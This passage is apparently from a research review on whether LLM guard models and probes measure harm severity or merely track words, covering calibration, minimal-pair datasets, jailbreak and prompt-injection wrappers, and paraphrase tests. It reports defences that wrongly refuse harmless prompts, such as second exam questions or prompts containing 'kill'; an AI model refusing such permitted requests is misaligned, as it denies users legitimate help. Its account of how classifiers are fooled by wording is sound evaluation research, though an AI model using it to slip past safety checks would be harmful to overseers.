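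Here |B_m| is the number of verdicts in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It gives another 20 with a confidence of 60% and gets 60% of those right. The error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 percentage points.

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. On one set of prompts, three of the four models that Liu and colleagues plotted gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Accurate verdicts didn't guarantee good probabilities, since WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts.

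Better calibration wouldn't necessarily make these scores better measures of severity. A perfectly calibrated model should be almost certain about any text that clearly breaks the policy, however mild the harm. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies that Liu and colleagues tested, divides the log odds of "unsafe" by a constant T. With T = 2, scores of 0.98 and 0.88 become 0.88 and 0.73. The texts stay in the same order, so the rank correlation with severity doesn't change.

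Overconfidence makes it harder to test whether a classifier's scores track severity. When most harmful texts score between 0.99 and 1, rounding to two decimals removes nearly all the differences between them, so a study should use the unrounded log odds.

### High Perspective scores and human judgement

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a Perspective score is a probability of toxicity and doesn't measure severity. The paper compares these scores with human judgements of text from language models, before and after applying several methods to make the models less toxic. At least three people rated each text.

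People were more likely to call the original language model's texts toxic when their Perspective scores were higher. But after detoxification, people judged far fewer of the texts scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied. The gap grew as detoxification got stronger, and after the strongest interventions most of these texts were false alarms.

This could happen without any change in how Perspective scores a given text. Suppose 60% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones score above 0.75. If 10% of all texts are toxic, 87% of the high-scoring ones are toxic. If detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts to 0.5%, only 23% of the high-scoring ones are toxic, and the rest are the classifier's mistakes.

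The mistakes suggest that the classifiers rely on words. Welbl and colleagues found that wrongly flagged texts contained identity terms disproportionately often. One language model was trained only on documents with Perspective scores of up to 0.05. Of the texts it generated that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The study doesn't test severity, however, because Welbl and colleagues merged the annotators' "toxic" and "very toxic" answers before comparing them with the scores.

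### Offensiveness ratings without swear words

*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments, provides an early and fairly direct test of grades without obvious trigger words. Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most and least offensive (best-worst scaling), rather than rating each comment on a scale. With comments A, B, C and D, choosing A as the most offensive and D as the least orders five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

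Each comment appeared in eight groups of four, and six people judged each group, which gives 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of judgements in which people chose it as the most offensive of the four minus the share in which they chose it as the least, so scores run from −1 to 1. When Hada and colleagues split the judgements into random halves, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88.

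They then trained three neural networks to predict the scores. BERT is a general language model, HateBERT is a version of it with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, and the BiLSTM is a smaller network that reads word vectors in both directions. The table gives each network's correlation with the human scores when trained and tested on different versions of the data:

| Comments | HateBERT | BERT | BiLSTM |
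|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.831 |
| All, with identity terms replaced by a neutral marker | 0.883 | 0.869 | 0.824 |
| 5,132 without swear words | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| 5,151 with scores between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.659 |

Identity terms made almost no difference. Swear words seem to matter more, but Hada and colleagues warn that the correlations with and without them aren't directly comparable because the scores cover different ranges.

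The error figures suggest that the narrower range of human scores accounts for most of the fall in correlation. HateBERT's mean squared error was 0.025 on all comments and 0.023 on those without swear words, so its typical error hardly changed. Mean squared error is roughly the variance of the human scores times 1 − r², where r is the correlation, which implies that the variance fell from about 0.12 to 0.07. When the scores vary less, errors of the same size produce a lower correlation.

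HateBERT graded comments without swear words about as precisely as it graded the full set. This is good evidence against the simplest keyword hypothesis, that the scores depend almost entirely on swear words. It doesn't rule out reliance on other lexical features, because comments without swear words still contain words like "stupid" and "awesome", and Hada and colleagues didn't test an n-gram model.

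The average pleasantness of a comment's words, taken from a published word list, correlated with offensiveness at −0.301. This weak lexical measure accounts for about 9% of the variance in offensiveness, while HateBERT's predictions account for 78%. A TF-IDF model trained on the offensiveness scores would probably do far better than 9%, so the 69-point gap is weak evidence of how much HateBERT adds to a good lexical baseline.

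The selection of comments may also have made the task easier for a word-counting model. Hada and colleagues chose a third of the comments because they contained very negative words, and another third because they contained words that express strong excitement. Only 25 comments scored in the top tenth of the range, so the results provide little evidence about the order among the most offensive texts.

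HateBERT learned degrees of offensiveness from graded scores here, but a guard model trained on yes-or-no labels may not have learned them.

### When word overlap beats a judge model

Word overlap did surprisingly well in Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, a benchmark for methods that score the harmfulness of a chatbot's answers. They count an answer as harmful only if some of its content is unsafe, addresses the request and would be useful for carrying it out. The first version of the benchmark has 238 harmful requests. For each, the methods score 12 answers:

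- four harmful answers
- three safe answers: a refusal, a warning against the request and a redirection to something legitimate
- three irrelevant answers, taken from other harmful requests
- two useless answers: a repetition of the request and an empty affirmation such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide after it

To pass, a method has to score the lowest-scoring harmful answer above every safe answer. Let V_h be that lowest score, V_s the highest score of a safe answer and V_iu the highest score of an irrelevant or useless one. The effectiveness score over N requests is

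$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{I}_1(V_h, V_s)\cdot \mathbb{I}_2(V_h, V_{iu})$$

𝕀₁ is 1 if V_h is higher than V_s and 0 otherwise. 𝕀₂ is 1 if V_h is higher than V_iu, 0.5 if they are equal and 0 if V_h is lower. If the four harmful answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best safe answer scores 0.2 and an empty affirmation scores 0.6, the method gets half a point for this request. If the affirmation scored 0.65 instead, the method would get no points.

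This measure is demanding because one misplaced answer can make a method fail a request even if it gets 31 of the 32 comparisons right. A method that got each comparison right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 52% of the requests.

The methods that did best compare an answer with two harmful reference answers to the same request. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the answer and a reference share. METEOR also counts shared words, but it accepts synonyms and penalizes differences in word order. The table shows results from the first version:

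| Method | Overall | Harmful answers against refusals | Harmful answers against empty affirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.634 | 0.992 | 0.895 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.563 | 0.979 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's instructions (best judge) | 0.523 | 0.996 | 0.570 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.506 | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.456 | 0.920 | 0.489 |
| Search for refusal phrases (best of three) | 0.008 | 0.492 | 0.412 |

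The judge models recognised refusals almost perfectly and lost points mainly by scoring empty affirmations as high as harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 had a different disadvantage. Its policy covers only whether an answer is safe, so it mostly gave harmful and useless answers the same verdict, which earns half a point. Its overall score of 0.456 is almost exactly half of its 0.920 on refusals.

In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues test more methods and report higher scores. ROUGE-1 recall, the share of a reference's words that also occur in the answer, reached 0.823 with words reduced to their stems and 0.794 without stemming. METEOR reached 0.765 and the best existing judge, StrongREJECT, 0.750. One passage attributes the 0.823 to the strongest classifier, but the results table lists only 0.613 for the best existing classifier. The table is more likely to be right, because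 Yang and colleagues also report that a new judge with a score of 0.786 beats METEOR but not the two ROUGE-1 variants.

Recall may work so well partly because it rewards length. A ten-word empty affirmation can contain at most 10% of the words in a 100-word reference. A long answer on the same topic will contain many more, including common words like "the" and "you". ROUGE-2, which requires matching word pairs, reached only 0.050 in the first version, since two people explaining the same thing rarely use the same pairs.

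These results don't support the keyword hypothesis, even though ROUGE-1 is a purely lexical measure. ROUGE-1 doesn't use a list of alarming words. It compares each reply with reference answers that already show what a harmful reply to that request looks like, and a filter that receives a new message has no such reference. The results are a serious criticism of judge models, which scored promises to help as if they were actual help, but they show little about whether the models' scores depend on trigger words.

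HarmMetric Eval does not test severity either. Its answers belong to different types, and a method can get full marks while ranking the four harmful answers in any order.

Yang and colleagues also used word overlap to improve a judge. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on 300 answers, 200 labeled using ROUGE-1 recall and 100 labeled by people. The model reached 0.896 overall and 0.967 against empty affirmations. It agreed with a separate set of human labels from HarmBench on 82.9% of answers, compared with 82.5% for HarmBench's own classifier. The scores of a judge trained this way could carry a good deal of lexical information and still be more accurate than those of the other judges.

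### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies reports the partial correlation between a guard model's score and human severity ratings, controlling for an n-gram baseline. BingoGuard compares scores with severity but has no lexical control, and Ruddit's networks are not guard models. Tayebi Arasteh's study includes this calculation for a graded label, but its subject is medical claims.

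Testing whether the grades track severity better than words do would require several thousand harmful texts with severity ratings. The ratings should come from people who haven't seen a model's suggestion. Best-worst scaling would suit the task because it captures small differences in severity. Using two separate groups of annotators would let researchers estimate how reliable the ratings are.

The texts should cover every severity level within each topic. If most texts about weapons were severe and most texts with profanity were mild, vocabulary would predict severity, and so would any classifier that recognised topics. The same writers or language models should also write texts at every level, so that style doesn't reveal the level.

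The comparison requires enough texts both to detect a small partial correlation and to train a strong lexical baseline. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.10 requires about 780 unrelated texts, and the same chance of detecting one of 0.05 requires about 3,100. FlexBench has roughly 1,000 prompts above the benign tier, which is enough to detect the larger correlation but probably too few to train a strong lexical baseline.

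Ruddit could provide a preliminary answer without new ratings. A researcher could train a TF-IDF model on its offensiveness scores, run a current guard model on the same comments and compute the partial correlation among the more offensive ones. The result would apply to rude Reddit comments and might not hold for very different content, such as instructions for building a weapon.

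## Tests that keep the words and change the meaning

A partial correlation controls for words statistically, so its result depends on the quality of the lexical baseline. Researchers can also control for words by pairing a harmful text with a harmless one that shares nearly all its vocabulary. A word-counting model then has little basis for separating the two, so a classifier that still scores the harmful one higher must be using something else. The weakness of this test is that the few words that differ may be enough to reveal the label.

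### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, many because they contain words like "kill". A classifier that relies on such words should score these prompts higher than ordinary harmless ones.

AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so a harmless prompt can score high enough to be blocked without lowering the AUROC. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a harmless question about killing a process scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 blocks the harmless question, but the AUROC is still 1, and raising the threshold to 0.55 fixes the mistake. If the harmless question scores 0.85 instead, it outranks two of the harmful prompts, and no threshold can pass it while blocking all three. If AUROC falls when XSTest prompts replace ordinary harmless ones, the classifier therefore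 ranks some XSTest prompts above harmful ones.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared four safety classifiers on harmful prompts from three benchmarks and harmless prompts from XSTest and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The one with nine billion parameters, which must be ShieldGemma, had an AUROC of 0.94 but detected only 30% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate.

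An AUROC of 0.94 can hide a much worse result on the alarming prompts. If a share w of the harmless prompts comes from XSTest, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{XSTest}}$$

With invented AUROCs of 0.99 for ordinary prompts and 0.79 for XSTest, and a quarter of the harmless prompts from XSTest, the average is 0.94. At a false alarm rate of 1%, at most 4% of the XSTest prompts in this example could score above the threshold, so a few high-scoring ones could raise the threshold considerably. ShieldGemma's low detection rate fits this explanation, but it would also fit a policy mismatch, since harmful prompts on topics outside ShieldGemma's six harm types might score low regardless of the harmless prompts. A separate AUROC for each source of harmless prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

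Llorente-Saguer also tested a very simple score. He used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca to find a direction in a language model's activations that separated the two groups, then scored new prompts by how far they lay along it. Across 12 small models, the best version had an average AUROC of 0.982 and detected 80% of harmful prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%. It also performed well on XSTest, even though none of the 200 training prompts came from there. A word-counting model trained on so few prompts would have had little chance to learn when "kill" is harmless.

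Surface form could still explain part of this success. Nearly all AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and most Alpaca prompts don't, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation to keep it from separating the two sets. But AdvBench consists of direct instructions, while XSTest's prompts are mostly short questions, and a score that depended on this difference would rank XSTest's prompts low because of their form. Harmful prompts in the same style as XSTest's would make a fairer comparison.

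The directions also depended on how he summarised the activations. One method keeps the highest value of each activation over all the words in the prompt, so a single word can determine that value. Another uses only the activations at the end of the prompt. The two methods gave directions about 73° apart, and both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A high AUROC therefore doesn't identify a unique internal "harm signal", and one direction could depend more on word choice than another.

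Training data can also explain a good result on XSTest. Some developers, like the Qwen Team, write similar-looking safe and unsafe prompts for training because classifiers overreact to alarming words. A classifier that has seen many harmless uses of "kill" may have learned to read the context, or only that "kill" next to "process" is fine, which a 2-gram model could also learn. WildGuard's developers trained it on their own large dataset, so a high AUROC on XSTest would be more convincing if someone first checked that dataset for similar phrases.

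### Pairs that share most of their words

Harmless prompts with alarming words cover only half of the problem. Wu and Wei built datasets of minimal pairs, in which each harmful text has a harmless partner with much the same wording.

The general harm dataset draws on 183,660 requests from 31 public sources. Anthropic's Claude rewrote each request as a real person might type it, without openly stating the crime. It then wrote a harmless version that kept as many words as it could. In one pair, the harmful request is about how people get cash out of an account "they do not own", and the harmless version has "they jointly own" instead. The dataset has 522,671 pairs. The median pair changes seven words, and 15% change three or fewer.

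Changing seven words can still leave lexical cues. If the harmless twins often contained "official" and the harmful requests rarely did, a word-counting model could use "official" to recognise the twins. While Claude was writing the pairs, Wu and Wei therefore used a program to count, for each word, the pairs in which it appeared only in the harmful request and those in which it appeared only in the twin. When the difference reached 30 pairs, the program listed the word for later pairs to use on the side where it had appeared less often. They later did the same for two-word combinations.

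The reason for balancing is easiest to see in logistic regression on word counts. Let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the word counts of the harmful and the harmless text in pair i. With all word weights at zero, the slope of the training loss L is

$$\nabla L(0) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(x_i^+ - x_i^-\right)$$

If every word occurs equally often on both sides of the pairs, the slope of the loss at zero weights is zero for every word. The loss is convex, so no other weights can lower it, and the trained model gives every text a score of 0.5. It fails even though the words in each pair differ, because no word is more common on one side overall.

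Wu and Wei didn't achieve this balance completely. Once the pairs were written, those with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the twin by 13,896, despite the threshold of 30. For "own", the twin-only pairs were more common, by 14,815. Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for six groups of such words, which reduced the imbalance to 7,377 for "never" and 5,988 for "own".

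The remaining imbalance for any one word is small. A rule that flagged every text with "never" would have a hit rate only 1.4 percentage points above its false alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.507. But a TF-IDF model can combine thousands of such weak cues. Wu and Wei plot its AUROC on their own datasets without printing the values, so readers can only estimate from the chart how much lexical information is left.

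Two of their filters may even have added cues. One rejected pairs whose harmful request contained certain stock words for crime, and the other rejected pairs whose harmless twin contained certain phrases about avoiding detection. Each filter checked only one side of the pair, so those phrases about avoiding detection can occur only in the dataset's harmful requests.

Some twins also change the topic. In one pair, a request to argue that a minority riots over nothing becomes a question about why a riot inquiry made twelve recommendations. A classifier could tell these apart by recognising the language of public administration. The 15% of pairs that differ by at most three words are a stricter test, and separate results for them would be useful.

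Some of the labels are also wrong. A model that checked each text without seeing its partner flagged a problem in 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei left these pairs in.

### One text under two rules

Wu and Wei's policy dataset controls the wording of the content completely by pairing examples that show the same content. Each example combines the content, usually a request and a chatbot's reply, with one clause from a content policy, and the task is to decide whether the content violates the clause. In one example, the clause names a category that the source dataset assigns to the content, such as privacy violation, while in the other it names a category that the source doesn't assign, such as violence.

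A score that measured only how harmful the content was would be the same for both examples. An additive word model does hardly better, for much the same reason it fails on the two questions about driving after four beers. The content adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, so only the weights of the clauses can decide the order. To order a pair correctly, the model must give more weight to whichever clause the text violates. If half the texts violate only the privacy clause and half violate only the violence clause, training gives neither clause a larger weight, and the model performs at chance.

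Wu and Wei don't report balancing the clauses in this way, and the harm categories in the source datasets aren't equally common. Suppose that 75 of 100 pieces of content violate clause A but not B, and the other 25 violate B but not A. A model that always scored A higher, whatever the content, would have an AUROC of 0.75. A baseline given only the clause would show how much of the result comes from differences in how often each clause is violated.

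Even if perfectly balanced, the policy task wouldn't exclude every lexical method. It rules out adding up word weights, but not matching words between the content and the clause. A model that counted shared words might match a text about private data to a clause about privacy without understanding either. Wu and Wei found a similar leak in their dataset of true and false statements. Each false statement has an answer that is true of somebody else, but for questions about people's given names, the true answer often resembles the full name in the statement. A classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these questions.

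The policy labels are also less certain than the construction suggests. For some sources, annotators voted on every category, and Wu and Wei treated a clause as "not violated" only if nobody had voted for it. Other sources list only the categories that apply, but an unlisted category may still fit the content.

### What probes achieve on the pairs

Wu and Wei made two more datasets from the same kind of request pairs. In the jailbreak dataset, they placed both requests of a pair inside the same wrapper, usually a public jailbreak template. About a fifth of the examples encode the request, for instance by replacing letters, so its words don't appear in plain text. In the prompt injection dataset, they placed the request inside material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They still labeled each example by whether the request is harmful, so a harmless instruction hidden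 in an email counts as harmless.

Wu and Wei trained probes on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The probe in the table reads all of a model's layers, scores every token and uses the highest smoothed score. The AUROCs come from curves they fitted to their results with a million labels, and no measured value is more than 0.023 from its curve.

| Dataset | AUROC, 0.5 billion parameters | AUROC, 72 billion parameters | Labels the largest model needs for an AUROC of 0.90 |
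|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.93 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Prompt injection | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.86 | 0.94 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.80 | 0.93 | 20,000 |

The result with 120 labels is in some ways stronger evidence than the result with a million. A million labels are enough for a probe to learn the small imbalances that remain after balancing. With 120 labels, or about 60 pairs, most words in the test set appear in the training data at most once or twice, so the probe can't have learned a separate weight for each. It must rely on something the language model already represents, which could be harmful intent or something cruder, such as whether the changed words belong to a respectable field like public administration.

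The probe needs far more labels to detect policy violations than general harm, perhaps because it has to learn how the content relates to the clause. Label errors may also contribute.

The AUROC is lower for jailbreak than for general harm, although the requests are largely the same, so the wrapper makes the harm harder to detect. Encoding probably causes part of the drop. A word-counting model can still detect some encoded requests, because reversing the order of the words leaves their counts unchanged, and the model can learn a word with replaced letters as a new word.

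Larger models do better on every dataset, although all of them receive the same words. This suggests that the probes use what a model computes from the text. However, larger models also have more activations, and the number of probe weights rises from 21,504 to 655,360. The extra activations could store more detail about individual words, so the improvement with size isn't conclusive on its own.

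AUROC may understate how well a score separates the two texts in each pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless texts score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.4 and 0.2 in another. The score ranks both pairs correctly. But AUROC also compares texts from different pairs, and the harmful 0.4 is below the harmless 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. For minimal pairs, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly is a more direct measure, because comparing texts within a pair controls for everything they share.

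These results come from probes that Wu and Wei trained on the pairs themselves. They show that a language model's activations contain information about harm that simple word weights would struggle to supply. A deployed guard model may not use that information, because it learned from other data, in which words may have been enough. Running guard models such as ShieldGemma on the general harm pairs, without further training, would test this directly.

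### Taking the telling words out

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that probes for detecting malicious requests to AI agents are sophisticated keyword counters. The probes often do almost perfectly across datasets, but when the researchers removed highly predictive words, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 for several language models.

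The size of the fall is puzzling, because a probe that has lost all useful information should have an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.10, the order is mostly reversed. The edited texts therefore still contain a strong signal, since flipping the scores would give an AUROC of 0.90.

The reversal may occur because the edit affects mainly the malicious prompts. Suppose a malicious prompt scores +2, with +5 from its alarming words and −3 from the rest, while a harmless prompt scores −1. Removing the alarming words lowers the malicious prompt's score to −3, below the harmless prompt's. A keyword counter could produce this reversal, so the result is compatible with the paper's conclusion. But a probe that responds to meaning might also respond to the missing words, or to a replacement that occurs mostly in harmless text. The edit would then have added a new signal that changes the score.

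Removing words can change the meaning too. A request to write malicious software may no longer be malicious without the words describing what the software should do, and a low score would then be correct. Human judges could check which edited prompts are still harmful. Removing the same number of random words from both kinds of prompt would show how much damage the editing itself causes.

In their toxicity test, Lee and Kondor dropped whole texts that contained telling words instead of editing them, which avoided damaged text. Their probe did no worse. They studied a different kind of harm and a different probe, so the two results don't contradict each other.

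For scores with no natural direction, Llorente-Saguer uses the "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This is reasonable when nobody knows in advance which end of a scale means harm, but applying it to the edited prompts would turn the probe's reversed 0.10 into 0.90 and hide its failure.

*The Illusion of Intent* also tests standard probes on harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and finds further weaknesses. In a pilot study, training on such pairs made probes considerably more robust. This fits Wu and Wei's results well, since such training stops a probe from relying on words alone.

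### Revealing a prompt piece by piece

A score for a complete prompt doesn't show which part of the prompt affected it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, gave guard models a prompt in small steps from left to right and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each step. They illustrate the method with a harmless XSTest prompt about credit card details and two variants. One variant moves the phrase "credit card details" to another position. The other tests whether the guards take into account that the card's owner is fictional.

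The harmful-looking phrase largely determined the verdicts. In guard models that process text from left to right, confidence became very high as soon as such a phrase appeared, even when it was misleading, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict.

A jump in the score isn't necessarily a mistake. Somebody who has read only the beginning of a question about credit card details has good reason to be suspicious. What matters is whether the score comes down again once the prompt makes clear that the owner is fictional. The size of the jump matters as well. Suppose 80 of every 100 prompts with a certain beginning turn out to be harmful, so the right score at that point is 0.8. If the next words raise the score to 1 in 60 cases, they have to lower it to 0.5 on average in the other 40, because the average must still be 0.8. In general, a well-calibrated score s satisfies

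$$\mathbb{E}[s_{t+1} \mid \text{text up to } t] = s_t$$

A guard model violates this rule if its scores jump near 1 and then fall back in many prompts, which would be evidence that it overreacts. Checking this requires many prompts of the kind that users send. XSTest's harmless prompts aren't suitable by themselves, because they were chosen to look harmful.

Verdicts that flip when a phrase is moved are also evidence against the simplest keyword hypothesis, since single-word counts ignore order. A guard whose verdict depends on where "credit card details" appears is using word order, although not in a helpful way, and it may still be following a surface pattern.

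Lek and colleagues blame the usual training method, in which a guard model only has to predict one word, the verdict. Any feature that separates the training examples will do. Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, asks how probable the text is as an unsafe text and as a safe one:

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

A positive score means that the label "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does. LLaDA-Guard reportedly flagged fewer harmless prompts containing alarming cues than other guards did. Its calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

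LLaDA-Guard uses the same likelihood ratio as the lexical baseline with two n-gram models. That baseline also scores every word but is purely lexical, so scoring every word doesn't guarantee that the result reflects meaning. If LLaDA-Guard's scores reflect meaning better, the reason must be that its language model predicts each word from the whole context.

### Harmless inputs rejected for a single word

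Inserting one word into a harmless text directly tests whether that word affects a verdict. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to defences against prompt injection, attacks that hide instructions in the text a chatbot receives. The study covers chatbots trained to resist such attacks and separate filters that check a prompt before the chatbot receives it.

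Li and colleagues made two altered versions of each harmless prompt. In one they inserted a word that is common in attacks, and in the other a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If insertions caused refusals just by making a prompt look odd, false refusals should rise for both versions. A single attack-related word increased false refusals by up to 50%, while the matched terms had no such effect.

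The control makes this good evidence that the words themselves caused rejections. But 50% is the largest increase, so it is weak evidence about a typical defence. One of the test sets has only 113 prompts, so a refusal rate near 50% on it has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The test also measures refusals rather than graded scores. A graded score might reasonably rise a little when a word common in attacks appears, as long as the rest of the prompt keeps it well below the threshold.

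Some of these defences reacted even more strongly to position. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often the chatbot refused each. The questions in this table come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Chatbot | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
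| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Vocabulary can't explain these differences, because both positions contain the same kind of question. Li and colleagues suggest that the defences learned to associate the later part of a prompt with attacks, because the attacks in their training data usually appeared there. The refusals may be more reasonable than they look, since these defences are supposed to ignore extra instructions and a second, unrelated question resembles one. However, a user who asks two questions is unlikely to be satisfied with one answer.

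Some developers use the predictive value of words on purpose. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small guard model to classify prompts and to mark the words that explain its verdict. Their training method counts how often each word occurs in safe and in unsafe contexts and computes

$$\delta = \frac{|c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\text{unsafe}}|}{c_{\text{safe}} + c_{\text{unsafe}} + \epsilon}$$

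where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a word's label in the current prompt agrees with its more common use, the model pays an extra penalty for getting it wrong. Otherwise δ is set to zero. The normal loss is multiplied by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label and γ controls how quickly the penalty shrinks as p rises.

Suppose "kill" occurs in 90 unsafe contexts and 10 safe ones, so δ is 0.8. With p = 0.1 and γ = 2, the loss for misjudging "kill" in a question about killing a person is 65% higher than normal. The loss for an equally bad mistake about killing a computer process does not increase. Training therefore puts more weight on a word's usual meaning than on the exceptions that XSTest collects.

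Islam and Surdeanu argue that the model still learns the exceptions, because its inputs and labels depend on context. When both were trained on Aegis 2.0, their largest model had a higher F1 than a plain classifier of the same size on two unfamiliar datasets, with 79.0 against 76.7 on WildGuardMix and 70.0 against 61.2 on ToxicChat. The word counts evidently didn't ruin its performance, although the training on explanations may explain the higher scores. Both datasets mix all kinds of prompts, so a few more false alarms on harmless uses of "kill" would barely change these scores.

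## Tests that keep the meaning and change the words

Invariance tests can use paraphrases, translations or irrelevant insertions. If a classifier's score depends on meaning, it should stay about the same after these changes. A classifier that gave every text a score of 0.5 would pass these tests without measuring harm, so a good classifier must also pass tests with minimal pairs.

### Measuring a change that shouldn't happen

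For n texts xᵢ and their edited versions xᵢ′, the two basic measures are the mean score change D and the rate of changed verdicts F:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s(x_i') - s(x_i)| \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{I}\,[v(x_i') \neq v(x_i)]$$

Here s is the score, v is the verdict, and 𝕀 is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. The measures can give different results. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the verdict, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.55, which is eleven times as large, does not. D is more informative about a graded score, but most studies report F.

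With several paraphrases of each text, one can also estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from wording:

$$\text{wording share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Suppose scores for paraphrases of the same text have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the texts' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Wording then accounts for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20%, of the variance in scores.

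Both measures need a control, such as a change of spacing or an unrelated sentence inserted in the same place. The control needs as many attempts as the real edit. If each of ten paraphrases has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, there is a 40% chance that at least one will change it.

Someone also has to check that the edit preserved the meaning. Even then, a paraphrase may keep the words the classifier relies on. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies how to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. With the help of a wording cue, a classifier could pick out that step in all 285 records. When those steps were reworded with their meaning well preserved, the same classifier, without retraining, still found the right step in 273 records. The right step's average lead over the best-scoring other step fell from 3.67 to about 2.1. So a classifier's choices can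 stay largely stable under paraphrase even when it uses the wording. Running the lexical baseline on the paraphrases would expose this problem. If the baseline's verdicts hardly change, the paraphrases are too close to the originals for a classifier's stable verdicts to prove much.

### Guard models and paraphrased answers

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrases of language models' answers. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and then discarded those that it judged to differ in meaning. The guard's score is the probability that an answer is safe, so 1 is the safe end of the scale. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase moved the score across 0.5, depending on the score of the original:

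| Guard model | Original at 0.25 or below | Original in between | Original at 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The groups must differ greatly in size, so the rates in the first column, where the guards had confidently called the originals unsafe, may be less alarming than they look. A rate of 0.06% is possible only in a group of more than 1,500 answers, whereas 50%, 60% and 75% could come from groups of five or fewer. Pinneri and Louizos summarise each guard by the unweighted average of its three rates, which is 44.5% for the larger Llama Guard. If 980 of 1,000 answers were in the safe group and ten in each of the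 others, that guard's overall rate would be about 1.6%.

Average scores can hide rare but extreme changes too. Pinneri and Louizos wrote polite refusals by hand and attached each to many different prompts. Llama Guard gave a suggestion to change the topic an average score of 0.962, close to the 0.999 it gave a standard refusal. For at least one prompt, however, it scored the suggestion 0.98 lower than the standard refusal, which is nearly the whole scale.

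Some of the automatic paraphrases probably changed the meaning. On a public set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, 36% of the pairs the filter accepted had a rating below 4 out of 5. The share should be lower among sentences that a model wrote as paraphrases, but the published examples include the pair "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access." The second allows authorised access, so a somewhat higher score might be justified, but Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

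#### Training for consistency

Paraphrases can also serve as training data without any human labels. Pinneri and Louizos computed a target score p̂ for each set of n paraphrases and trained the guard to reduce the average distance of the scores pᵢ from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

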